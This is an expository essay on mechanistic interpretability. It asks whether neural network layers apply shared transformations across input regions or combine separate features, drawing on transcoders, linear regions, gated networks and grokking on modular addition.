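# Do neural networks apply one transformation across a region of inputs, or combine separate features?

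## The question, and how the two answers differ

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Between layers, the input is represented by a list of numbers called activations. A list of 100 numbers is a point in a 100-dimensional space, so every input corresponds to a point in each layer's activation space, and a layer maps points in one space to points in the next. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, want to describe this mapping in terms a person can follow. There are two competing kinds of description.

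One answer, feature composition, is that a layer detects many separate properties of the input, and each detected property adds its own contribution to the output. The other is that the layer has a smaller set of transformations and applies the same one to every input in some region of activation space. For example, a layer that helps translate English words into French might work like a word list, with separate entries for "dog" and "cat", or it might apply a single rule to all animal words, including any that were absent from its training. Both accounts can fit every output checked so far, but their predictions can differ for untested inputs or for the effect of altering the layer. Many of the current tools for analyzing networks are based on the assumption of feature composition.

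### Layers, features and transcoders

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe the standard picture in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Attention layers move information between tokens, MLP layers work on one token at a time, and both add their output to the residual stream. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, W_in, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix, W_out. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the activation of one neuron. The simplest such function in wide use is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off.

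Neural networks are hard to describe neuron by neuron because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. A 2023 article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Researchers therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that one direction in activation space represents, to a greater or lesser degree.

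To find features, researchers train a second, simpler model on the activations of the first. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output. In the notation of Dunefsky and colleagues, slightly shortened, it computes

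z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each feature has an encoder, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder, which is a column of W_dec. The encoder determines how strongly the feature responds to x, and the transcoder adds the decoder to the output in proportion to that response. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation, so that few features respond to any one input. The L0 is the average number of features that respond to an input.

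An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder describes what the layer does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder's decoders matched those vectors 52.6% better than an autoencoder's did, by average cosine similarity. Because this model is built to combine features, it cannot show how a transcoder treats a layer that works differently. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues worry about that case in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They think transcoders "shatter" a computation into very small pieces and can represent it differently and less efficiently than the underlying model does.

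### One matrix per linear region

A ReLU layer already applies one matrix to many inputs, in a sense that follows from its formula. Leaving out constant terms for the moment, the layer computes

y = W_out D(x) W_in x,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a one for every neuron that x switches on and a zero for every other. The list of ones and zeros is the activation pattern. All the inputs with the same pattern form a linear region, or polytope. Inside it D(x) stays the same, so the layer multiplies every input there by a single matrix, W_out D W_in. Constant terms, or biases, only add a fixed vector in each region. The matrix is also the layer's Jacobian, which says how the output changes under a small change of the input.

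The matrix is a sum over the neurons that are on. Neuron i contributes its column of W_out times its row of W_in, which is a rank-one matrix, so its output lies along the same direction whatever the input. Crossing the boundary where neuron i switches on therefore adds one rank-one matrix and leaves the other terms unchanged. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) restates that neighbouring regions whose on/off patterns differ in a single neuron share a flat face. If two inputs differ in the state of k neurons, their matrices differ by a matrix of rank at most k. A similar result holds through several layers. A lemma in *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) implies that flipping one neuron changes what later neurons compute only by multiples of a single vector.

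Some sharing between regions is therefore automatic. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that nearby polytopes should transform their inputs similarly, provided that no neuron has unusually large weights. They propose a group of nearby polytopes as the natural unit of meaning, and clustering activation patterns is one way to look for such groups. Distant regions are also related, because the layer builds all their matrices from the same set of neurons. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues point out that changing the weights of one unit alters many regions at once.

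A network with random weights is as linear by region as a trained one. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks that were learning to classify handwritten digits. The count starts near half the square of the number of neurons, or roughly 1,800 for three layers of twenty neurons, and changes little during training. Showing that a language model "applies a matrix" near some input is therefore not evidence of what the model has learned.

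The question also can't be whether regions share exactly the same matrix, because they rarely do. Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions, which each have one activation pattern, from linear regions in a stricter sense, where the network computes one linear function. They prove that the two nearly coincide for typical weights, meaning that most activation patterns have a different function. Exceptions occur, for example, when ReLUs zero out an entire layer. Three neurons acting on a plane usually divide it into seven activation regions, and m neurons in a space of at least m dimensions can divide it into 2^m, so two ordinary inputs to a large layer will hardly ever fall into the same one.

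Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether the matrices of many linear regions, across a range wide enough to hold many different inputs, agree closely in the directions in which those inputs vary. The second is whether one mechanism produces that agreement, if it exists. A shared transformation in the full sense requires both, because it is one map, usually a matrix, that the network applies through one mechanism to all the inputs in a region.

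Many current language models complicate the formula because their neurons are gated. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of such a neuron as σ(g)u, where g and u are computed separately from the input and σ is a smooth function. The neuron now turns on and off gradually, so the boundaries between regions are no longer sharp. Freezing σ(g) at its current value still gives a matrix that reproduces the output for that input, and *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* extends this method through attention and activation functions to the end of the model. The resulting matrix applies only at that input and must be recomputed for each new one. The Jacobian also differs from the frozen matrix, because a small change in x also changes g. Each neuron still adds a rank-one term to the Jacobian, but the direction it responds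 to now depends on x.

### Fifty words and a fifty-first

In a hypothetical example, a 100-dimensional layer maps the vectors for 50 English words to the vectors for their translations. The English vectors vary in only ten of these dimensions and are zero in the other 90.

The feature description has 50 entries. Each has an encoder of 100 numbers that matches one word and a decoder of 100 numbers that holds the translation, for a total of 10,000 numbers plus 50 thresholds. The alternative is a single matrix A of rank ten. Ten rows of 100 numbers pick out the ten coordinates that matter, and ten columns of 100 numbers write the result, for 2,000 in all. A gate, which determines whether the transformation applies and how strongly, adds 100 numbers and a threshold, bringing the total to about 2,100.

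Both descriptions fit all 50 words, but they predict different outputs for a 51st word that lies near the others in the same ten dimensions. If the layer has 50 separate features with high thresholds, none of them responds and the layer should output nothing useful. If the thresholds are lower, the features for a few nearby words respond and the output should be a blend of their translations. If the layer applies the gated matrix, the output should be Ax, which may be far from every stored translation. Anyone with access to the layer can check which output it produces. A layer that had only memorised its 50 pairs would not produce Ax, and the matrix would then be the wrong description, even though it is compact.

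The 50 vectors span only ten dimensions, so ten words with linearly independent vectors determine what A does to all 50, and the other 40 words test the fit. If all 50 vectors had been linearly independent, the fit would have proved nothing, because some matrix would have mapped them exactly to any 50 targets.

Another feature description is better than the word list. It uses the ten coordinates as features and pairs each with a second feature for the opposite sign, because ReLU passes only positive values. These 20 features need about 4,000 numbers and reproduce A exactly, including for the 51st word. However, about ten of them are active on every word, whereas the list needs only one active feature. A training penalty on activity therefore pushes a transcoder towards the list.

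Researchers faced a version of this question in word translation before language models took over the task. *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings* (2017) describes a method, which it credits to Mikolov and colleagues, that fits one matrix to a dictionary of a few thousand word pairs, applies it to the vector of a new word, and takes the nearest vector in the other language as the translation. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) tested whether one matrix works for all words. They fitted separate matrices to neighbourhoods of English words and tested each on held-out words, counting a translation as correct if the right German word was among the top ten candidates. The matrix fitted around "multivitamins" scored 68.2% in its own neighbourhood, 67.3% around "antibiotic", 59.2% around "disease"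 and 14.7% around "dinosaur", where a locally fitted matrix scored 77.1%.

A single map therefore worked on related vocabulary but failed on more distant words, as we would expect if each map holds only within a region. The size of the failure slightly overstates the case. Words about vitamins determine a matrix only in the directions in which those words vary, so it could fail on words about dinosaurs even if one good global matrix existed. A fairer comparison is with a matrix fitted to all the neighbourhoods together. That matrix scored 63.2% around "dinosaur" and did worse than the local matrix in all seven German neighbourhoods, but it did better in three of the seven Swedish ones. *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) reports a more extreme case, English to Chinese, in which a single map fails altogether in some subspaces. In all this work, researchers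 fitted the matrices between two finished sets of word vectors, so the results don't show whether a network computes such a map inside one of its layers.

### Where the descriptions coincide

Suppose an input is a sum of features v_i, present in amounts a_i. Because A is linear,

Ax = A(a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + …) = a_1 Av_1 + a_2 Av_2 + …

The right-hand side can be read as feature composition, in which the layer detects each v_i and adds its output Av_i, scaled by a_i. The left-hand side applies one matrix to the whole vector and gives the same result. An input can therefore consist entirely of features while the operation on it is a single transformation, so a list of the features in a layer does not show how the layer computes. Black and colleagues acknowledge this for the smallest case, writing that within a single polytope "the two views are identical".

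The units in the two answers are also similar. A transcoder feature is a small gated map of rank one, whose encoder both gates it and reads the input. A larger gated matrix separates gating from reading and writes in more directions. Mixtures of linear transforms replace a layer with a modest number of these matrices. A feature and a shared transformation are therefore two ends of a sliding scale, which has three parts.

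Rank is the easiest difference to measure. Lindsey and colleagues note that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed the number of features active on that input, because only active features contribute to it. If three features are active, the transcoder can respond to small input changes in at most three independent directions. A rank-ten matrix responds to changes in ten, including changes towards features that are absent from the current input.

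The two answers also differ in the breadth of the gate, meaning the range of inputs it opens on. A feature for one surname is active on a handful of tokens, while a shared transformation applies to every input in its region. Breadth alone does not distinguish the two, because a rank-one feature for plural nouns may also respond to thousands of words.

Finally, the two answers differ in whether the outputs for different features are tied together. With 1,000 features in the 100-dimensional space, a transcoder can choose each feature's decoder freely, which takes 100,000 numbers. A matrix A has only 10,000 numbers, and they fix every output, since the output for feature direction v_i must be Av_i. If the decoders of a trained transcoder all fit a single A, the features would look like samples of one operation. If each decoder followed its own rule, splitting the layer into features would have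 lost nothing. Tying also affects error. A feature-by-feature computation has to recover the amounts a_i from x, which is hard when features overlap, while multiplying by A skips that step.

### Four tests

If a layer applies one matrix across a region, its Jacobians at different points there should be nearly the same. Their similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the two matrices' entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. Identical matrices score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Nakashole and Flauger used the same formula to compare their translation maps. The maps for "multivitamins" and "antibiotic" scored 0.59, and those for "multivitamins" and "dinosaur" scored 0.14. Neighbouring linear regions have similar matrices anyway, so a high score means little unless it is compared with scores for equally distant pairs of points that straddle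 the supposed border, and with scores from an untrained copy of the network.

A low score does not refute sharing either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, expects superposition to blur the Jacobian. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help represent. Equal Jacobians are also compatible with two mechanisms, since one group of neurons could carry out the transformation A in half of the region and a second group could carry out the same A in the other half.

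Researchers also use the measure to compare a layer with its replacement at the same input. Lindsey and colleagues call the result Jacobian correlation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call it Jacobian alignment; here both are called Jacobian similarity. A replacement can match a layer's outputs but respond differently to changes in the input, as Olah's toy network shows. The network takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs plus one fixed input, with ones in the first three places, that made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a special feature that responds to the fixed input and produces the whole output. That output is correct, but changing the first coordinate changes all three outputs in the transcoder and only one in the original network. Adding a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians removed the feature. The Jacobians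 can also differ widely in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and its transcoder. They acknowledge that their comparison covers only infinitesimal changes, not larger interventions.

**Held-out inputs.** As in the test of the 51st word, a researcher fits both descriptions to some inputs, then uses each to predict the layer's output for others in the region. This is an easy way to separate a list from a rule, and moving the new inputs further away shows where the rule stops working. The new inputs must not be near-copies of the old ones, or the list will pass as well. Success shows that the layer behaves as if it applied the rule, but not how it produces that behaviour. Georg Lange, in an online discussion of unfaithful replacement models, gives the example of two systems that both multiply perfectly,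 one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. No new pair of numbers would distinguish them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same problem in a small logical network whose workings are known. Transcoders that write to several later layers at once can recast the network's multi-step computations as sums of single steps and still match its behaviour.

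An argument for the gated matrix is its shorter description, which takes 2,100 numbers where the list takes 10,000. The list needs 200 numbers per word, while the matrix needs 200 per unit of rank, plus the gate. The matrix is therefore shorter once there are more words than units of rank, which in the example happens at the eleventh word. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) defends the general principle for sparse autoencoders. It argues that researchers should prefer the explanation that takes the least information to communicate, which is sometimes different from the one that activates the fewest features, the standard they often use.

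The two answers differ in the example, and which is simpler depends on what one counts. On each input, the list uses one entry of rank one, while the matrix uses all ten of its ranks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which splits a network's own weights into components, penalises the summed rank of the components active on each input. By this measure alone, the word list's penalty is a tenth of the matrix's. But the method also requires the components to be faithful to the network's weights, which counts against the list. A freely trained transcoder does not have to meet that requirement. In any case, a short description is evidence more about the options available to the describer than about the network, which need not be economical.

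The most direct test is to change the supposed operation and check the effect on every input in the region. If the layer applies one transformation, replacing A with another matrix, or closing its gate, should change all 50 translations accordingly. The 51st should change with them, and words outside the region should stay the same. If the layer holds separate entries, an edit derived from some of the words will not change the others. The test also reveals whether two groups of neurons carry out the same matrix separately, because an edit to one group affects only half of the region.

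Studying one input at a time doesn't show how features interact across inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that drives a later feature on one input. This leaves open whether English surnames also drive the later feature, and whether Polish surnames always do.

The nearest published result concerns addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of transcoder features that match a small set of known arithmetic neurons, and accuracy on sums fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The damage spread over addition as a whole, so many sums depend on the same few parts. Those parts may apply one transformation, but they may instead be a channel that many separate rules share, since removing that channel would do the same harm. An edit that made every answer one too high would be much harder to explain by separate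 rules. Researchers would still need to check that the edited activations stay within the range the later layers normally receive, because outside that range those layers may behave in ways unrelated to addition.

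## What theory predicts about shared transformations

A deep network can apply one operation in many separate regions of its input space while storing the operation only once. An early layer maps those regions onto the same set of activations, so the later layers apply the same operation to all of them. This shows that shared transformations are possible, but not that training produces them. Theorists have studied what training produces in simplified networks, where they can calculate how the weights change.

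### Folding the input space

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a layer as a fold. A layer "identifies" two regions if it maps both to the same set of outputs. For instance, taking the absolute value of both coordinates of a plane identifies all four quadrants, like folding a sheet of paper twice. The next layer receives only the folded sheet, so whatever it computes applies in all four quadrants, and it can fold the sheet again. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) had already observed that a ReLU layer can map several input regions to equivalent inputs for the next layer.

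The tent map is a small example. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and uses two ReLU neurons:

T(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 1/2).

The second neuron is off up to x = 1/2, so T(x) = 2x there. Above 1/2, T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so x and 1 − x give the same output. Apart from scale, this is the two-neuron case of the fold that Montúfar and colleagues use in their proof. Five such layers, which have ten neurons in total, double the number of pieces five times and divide the interval into 32. Each piece has length 1/32, and the five layers stretch it over the whole range from 0 to 1. The first layer maps both 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2, so all later layers treat them identically. If the layers after these five compute a function g, the network computes 32 copies of g side by side, with every second copy mirrored. A single layer would need at least 31 neurons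 to produce 32 pieces, because each neuron adds at most one bend.

The example also shows how comparing Jacobians over the whole network can miss a shared transformation. Suppose the next layer multiplies the folded value by a weight w. The slope of the output with respect to x is then 32w on half of the pieces and −32w on the other half. Jacobians measured from the input therefore have a cosine similarity of −1 for about half of all pairs of pieces, even though the same weight acts on both pieces. The slope is w everywhere when measured from the layer after the folds. With more dimensions, the matrix for region r is G F_r, where F_r is the fold in that region and G is the later matrix that all the regions share. Balestriero and colleagues note that stacking layers in this way constrains the maps of different regions, so the set of maps is much less complex than their number suggests. In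 the one-dimensional example, an edit would reveal the shared transformation, because changing w changes all 32 pieces.

After the first layer folds the input, no later layer can distinguish 0.1 from 0.9, so folding helps only if both inputs have the same correct answer. The translation example is different because "dog" and "cat" need different outputs from the same rule. Transformers are less prone to losing such distinctions than the network above. Their layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the stream can hold both x and a folded copy.

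### How far trained networks fold

Montúfar and colleagues choose the weights by hand to prove a lower bound on the maximum number of linear regions that a network of a given shape can have. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the bound is about 34.7 million. For typical weights, Hanin and Rolnick estimate the number of regions as half the square of the number of neurons, which gives 4,608 for the same network. They trained this network to memorise random labels on random points in the plane, a task on which more regions should help. The number of regions rose by no more than a small constant factor, and training failed when there were the most points to memorise. They also counted regions along straight lines through the space of handwritten digits. A network of the same size had roughly 96 regions along a line, one per neuron, and only slightly more when it had to memorise false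 labels.

Hanin and Rolnick explain that a line crosses into a new region each time a neuron switches on or off. In the tent network, the second neuron of the fifth layer switches wherever the fourth layer's output equals 1/2, which happens 16 times between 0 and 1. For a neuron to switch this often, its input has to rise and fall repeatedly, crossing the neuron's threshold each time. They argue that this requires either large gradients or closely coordinated ones, and that gradient descent has difficulty learning either. The tent network has large gradients because its slopes double at every layer.

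Hanin and Rolnick's theorem limits the average number of regions per unit of volume to (cn)^d / d!, where n is the number of neurons, d is the input dimension and c is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem assumes that gradients stay moderate and that thresholds do not cluster tightly around particular values. Both assumptions hold for standard random weights in wide networks, but they are not guaranteed to hold after training, so the evidence on trained networks comes from experiments on small, fully connected ones. Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for networks with residual connections but have not checked the proofs. Current transformers use smooth gates, which blur the boundaries between regions.

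The low region counts are evidence against repeated folding through many layers, but not against shared transformations in general. A single fold only doubles the count, and a layer that applies one rank-ten matrix to 50 words needs no extra regions. Montúfar and colleagues looked for folding in a trained network by taking two examples that produced similar activation in one hidden neuron and adjusting one example until the activations matched exactly. This is weak support for folding, because a single neuron can have the same activation on many unrelated inputs, and a fold requires the activations of every neuron in the layer to match.

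A count of regions also doesn't show how similar their matrices are. In *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023) grouped regions by the distance between their linear functions. In a toy network that separates a disc from a surrounding ring, 90 linear functions formed a small number of clusters. In networks that classify handwritten digits, such grouping preserved much of the original performance, so these networks need fewer distinct linear functions than they have regions. But neighbouring regions would cluster to some extent anyway, and the clusters don't show whether one mechanism is responsible.

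### When a change of concept becomes a common shift

The simplest transformation a network could share across inputs is adding a fixed vector. In word vectors, for example, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". The parallelism score measures how closely two such steps align. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) define it for images that vary in shape and colour in *How are linear representations learned?* They subtract the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares, do the same for blue circles and squares, and compute the cosine similarity of the two differences. A score of 1 means that changing the shape moves the average activation in the same direction for both colours.

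To see what lowers the score, write the average activation of each class as

m + h a + k b + h k d,

where h is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and k is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The vector a is the effect of shape, b is the effect of colour, and d is the interaction, the part of the shape effect that changes sign with colour. The two differences are then 2(a + d) and 2(a − d). If a and d are orthogonal, as the theory assumes, the score is

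(1 − r) / (1 + r), with r = |d|² / |a|².

Yang and colleagues treat the interaction as noise and the shape effect as signal, so r is a noise ratio. The inputs have their own ratio, r_x, and the targets that the network learns to produce have theirs, r_y.

Their basic model is a linear network with one hidden layer. Each component of the hidden activations grows independently of the others, according to

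dλ/dt = 2γ λ λ_x λ_y / (1 + γλ)².

Here λ is the squared strength of the component in the hidden layer, λ_x and λ_y are its strengths in the inputs and targets, and γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is weaker. While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λ_x λ_y. If that product is greater for shape than for the interaction, the shape component pulls far ahead and the score approaches 1. Once λ is large, it grows only as the square root of λ_x λ_y t. The ratio of interaction to shape therefore settles at s = √(r_x r_y), and the final score is

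(1 − s) / (1 + s).

Suppose the noise ratio is 0.5 in the inputs and 0.02 in the targets. Then s = √0.01 = 0.1, and the hidden layer's final score is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The score is 0.33 for the raw inputs and 0.96 for the targets, so training moves the hidden layer's score most of the way from the first value to the second. If the targets contain no interaction, the final score is 1 however noisy the inputs are.

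The effect of initialization follows from the two phases of growth. Very small initial weights prolong the exponential phase, so the score comes close to 1 before it falls back to its final value. Yang and colleagues prove that the time the score spends near 1 grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the initial scale, so training may stop before the score starts to fall. With large initial weights, the score never rises much above its final value. These results assume that the score starts below its final value and that r_x r_y is less than 1.

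Depth increases the influence of the targets. With L hidden layers, the noise ratio in the last hidden layer settles at r_x^(1/(L+1)) r_y^(L/(L+1)). In the example above, four hidden layers raise the final score from 0.82 to 0.93, and further layers bring it closer to the targets' 0.96. If the targets were noisier than the inputs, depth would lower the score instead. In small residual networks that Yang and colleagues trained on images of coloured shapes, the final score rose with depth and the highest score fell with larger initial weights, as the theory predicts.

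ReLU weakens the influence of the targets. In an infinitely wide layer, with shape and colour equally strong, clean targets guarantee a final score of 1 only if the inputs' noise ratio is at most 1. At an input ratio of 2.7, the formula gives a score of 0.2, whereas a linear network would reach 1. For extremely noisy inputs, the score tends to −1, which means that the same change of shape moves the activation in opposite directions for the two colours. These scores are for the values that enter the nonlinear function. Yang and colleagues also prove that applying ReLU, leaky ReLU or a smooth S-shaped function either leaves the score unchanged or moves it closer to zero.

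They tested this last result on two large models by replacing the nonlinear function in a single MLP layer with a linear one and measuring the score just after that layer. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, they used 4,000 images of red and blue cubes and spheres and changed each of the 24 layers in turn. The score for shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, an open Google model, they changed the last of 35 layers and measured 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The score rose in all 18 directions, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242. They also trained a linear classifier on half of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart. Its average accuracy on the other half rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and accuracy rose or stayed the same in 17 of the 18 directions.

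The direction of these changes agrees with the theory, but the gain in accuracy is tiny. Each test set has 80 words, so the average gain is less than one word. The only decline, from 85.0% to 83.8% for French and Spanish, amounts to one word. The measurement also tests the theorem only indirectly, because it uses the residual stream, where the MLP output is one of many contributions.

The score tests for a shared shift, so a layer can apply the same matrix to every input and still score low. Suppose a layer rotates points on a circle by a quarter turn. The step from each point to its image has a different direction, and for points spread evenly around the circle, the average similarity of these steps is about zero. Gemma's 0.207 means that only about a fifth of the squared length of a typical translation step lies along the common direction. The rest could be specific to each word, or it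 could come from a matrix that moves different words differently. A high score doesn't show that any layer performs the shift either, since a word list whose entries all add the same vector would also score 1.

The score can still count against a shared matrix if two differences are exactly parallel when they enter a layer. Multiplying both by one matrix keeps them parallel, unless the result is zero, so a loss of parallelism would show that the layer treats the two contexts differently. But in real models the differences are only partly parallel when they enter, and a matrix can make such vectors more or less similar.

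The exact solution holds only if the output weights are at their optimum at every moment of training, the data contain two balanced binary concepts with orthogonal effects, and the loss is squared error. Language models, by contrast, represent many concepts in overlapping directions, and all their layers learn at once. Their targets are also noisy, because the preceding text only partly determines the next token. For such a model, the theory can suggest whether changing the depth or initialization should raise or lower the score, but it can't predict the score's value.

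### The race between shared and separate pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated deep linear networks, in which every module is a matrix with a gate that is either open or closed. Saxe and colleagues fix in advance which gates open for each input, which lets them calculate how quickly each matrix learns. A ReLU neuron is similar to a gated module, except that its own weights determine when it switches on.

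In the main example, a network has M input channels and M output channels, which gives M² possible routes from input to output. The correct mapping is the same on every route. Each input channel and each output channel has its own matrix. Between the input and output matrices, the network could use one hidden matrix for all routes or a separate one for each route, and both arrangements can fit the training data perfectly.

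Shared pathways learn faster than separate ones because gradient descent adds up the corrections from every task that uses a weight. Suppose a network has M input channels and M output channels, P routes between them pass through each hidden pathway, and training covers all the routes. The hidden weights then learn at a rate proportional to P/M², and the outer weights at a rate proportional to √P/M². With ten channels on each side and weights of equal size, full sharing makes the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as they would in separate pathways, and the outer weights ten times as fast. When one network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the separate ones have learned much.

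Sharing also lets a network handle routes that are missing from its training data, so testing it on those routes is a version of the test with the 51st word. In a simulation with seven channels on each side, Saxe and colleagues trained each input channel with only four of the output channels, and the network gave correct outputs on all the others. With ten channels, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes. They found a similar threshold with handwritten digits (10,000 routes) and small photographs (1,600 routes), after rotating or permuting the data differently for each channel. The initial weights had to be small. Networks with large initial weights did equally well on the trained routes but failed on the others, because each input channel kept its own random representation.

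The researchers set the gates in these networks so that sharing was possible, and they gave every route the same underlying mapping. Ordinary networks lack this advantage. When the researchers trained a standard ReLU network on XOR, it learned something close to a lookup table. XOR is a task with four examples in which the answer is positive if exactly one of two inputs is. The network's learning curve matched that of a gated network with a separate pathway for each example.

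In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) asked when a ReLU network shares a pathway across examples and when it uses a separate one for each. They added a third coordinate to the XOR task that separates positive from negative examples by a margin of 2Δ. A gated network with one pathway for each of the two classes can use this coordinate, while a network with four pathways, one per example, can solve the task without it. The ReLU network behaved like whichever gated network learned faster, and the switch came at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value, it behaved as if it had a pathway for each example, even though a single flat boundary could still have separated the classes. A network therefore may not learn a simpler rule even when one exists.

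Their larger task is a little closer to a language model's situation. The input names an object and a context, and the network has to list the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found no neurons in the trained ReLU network that were active in only one context. With three contexts, the network behaved like a gated network with one pathway that is always open and three more that are each open in two of the contexts. With C contexts, which they tested up to five, it has C of these additional pathways, each open in all contexts but one.

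The operation in a given context is therefore a sum of overlapping matrices. If A_0 belongs to the common pathway and A_j to the pathway that is closed in context j, the matrix for context c is

A_0 + (A_1 + … + A_C) − A_c.

The matrices for contexts c and d differ only by A_d − A_c. Each pathway also writes to properties that should be absent in the current context, and the other pathways cancel these errors. Neither of the two competing descriptions fits this layer well, because no context has a transformation to itself, the layer doesn't apply one matrix everywhere, and a search for separate context features would find nothing. Removing one pathway would change the outputs in every context but one.

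Jarvis and colleagues argue that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer on this task, no other arrangement learns as fast or has the same learning curve. In the last step of the argument, they compare the two remaining candidates by simulation. When they added a second hidden layer, every neuron in the first layer stayed on for every input, so that layer applied a single matrix to all the data. The gating moved to the second layer and kept nearly the same pattern. The theory matched this deeper network less closely, and the timing of learning varied across 100 runs.

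A gated network can match any ReLU network by copying the state of every neuron on every input. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that such a match explains something only if the gated network has few pathways. They have shown that few pathways are enough for small tasks. Their derivations also need small initial weights, squared error and data whose correlation matrices have the same singular vectors. Language models train on text with a different loss function, have far more activation patterns, and learn their gates and matrices together.

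The pathway-counting argument does not depend on all of these details, because gradients add up across tasks in any network that learns by gradient descent. If the argument also holds for language models, operations that many contexts require should end up in shared weights, while rare ones are more likely to have separate entries. Researchers could test this by making the same edits to a common operation and a rare one of the same form, then comparing the results.

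## Addition as a test case: rotation, lookup table or collection of rules

Arithmetic suits this question because researchers know in advance what a single uniform operation would look like. Finding the last digit of a sum, for example, is addition modulo 10. At one extreme, a network could store a table with an entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits, or 55 if order doesn't matter. At the other, it could place the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock. Adding 9 then rotates every digit by the same 324 degrees. The digit 6, at 216 degrees, moves to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, the position of 5.

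For a fixed second number b, this turn is a shared transformation, because one 2×2 matrix handles all ten digits. The matrix changes with b:

R(b) = cos(36°b) I + sin(36°b) J,

where I leaves a vector unchanged and J turns it by 90 degrees. All ten matrices are mixtures of the same two, and the mixing weights are the coordinates of b on the circle. A network that applies this rule exactly has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A ReLU layer can't do that directly.

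### Small networks trained on modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on most of the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. A table of the training pairs could not have answered the other 70%, so the network must have learned some rule.

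Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the weights. The embedding matrix, which gives each number its vector, places the numbers on circles at five frequencies. At frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart. With w = 2πk/113, the attention and MLP layers together produce

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the corresponding sine. The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score, or logit, proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer. A single frequency leaves near-ties. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 where the correct answer gets 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so the sum over frequencies separates the two.

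The evidence is strongest for the output side. The matrix from the neurons to the output scores has a rank of about ten, with one sine and one cosine direction for each of five frequencies. Along each of these ten directions, a single wave in a + b explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Every pair of numbers uses the same ten directions, which a shared operation would require but a lookup table would not.

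Earlier in training, the same network had held something like a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues found that it first memorised the training pairs, then built the circular mechanism alongside them. Test accuracy jumped only after weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed the memorised part. Grokking did not occur without such a penalty. In Saxe and colleagues' gated networks, the order was reversed, and the shared pathway learned first. One likely reason is that their fixed gates made sharing possible from the start, whereas this network had to arrange the numbers in circles before it could share anything.

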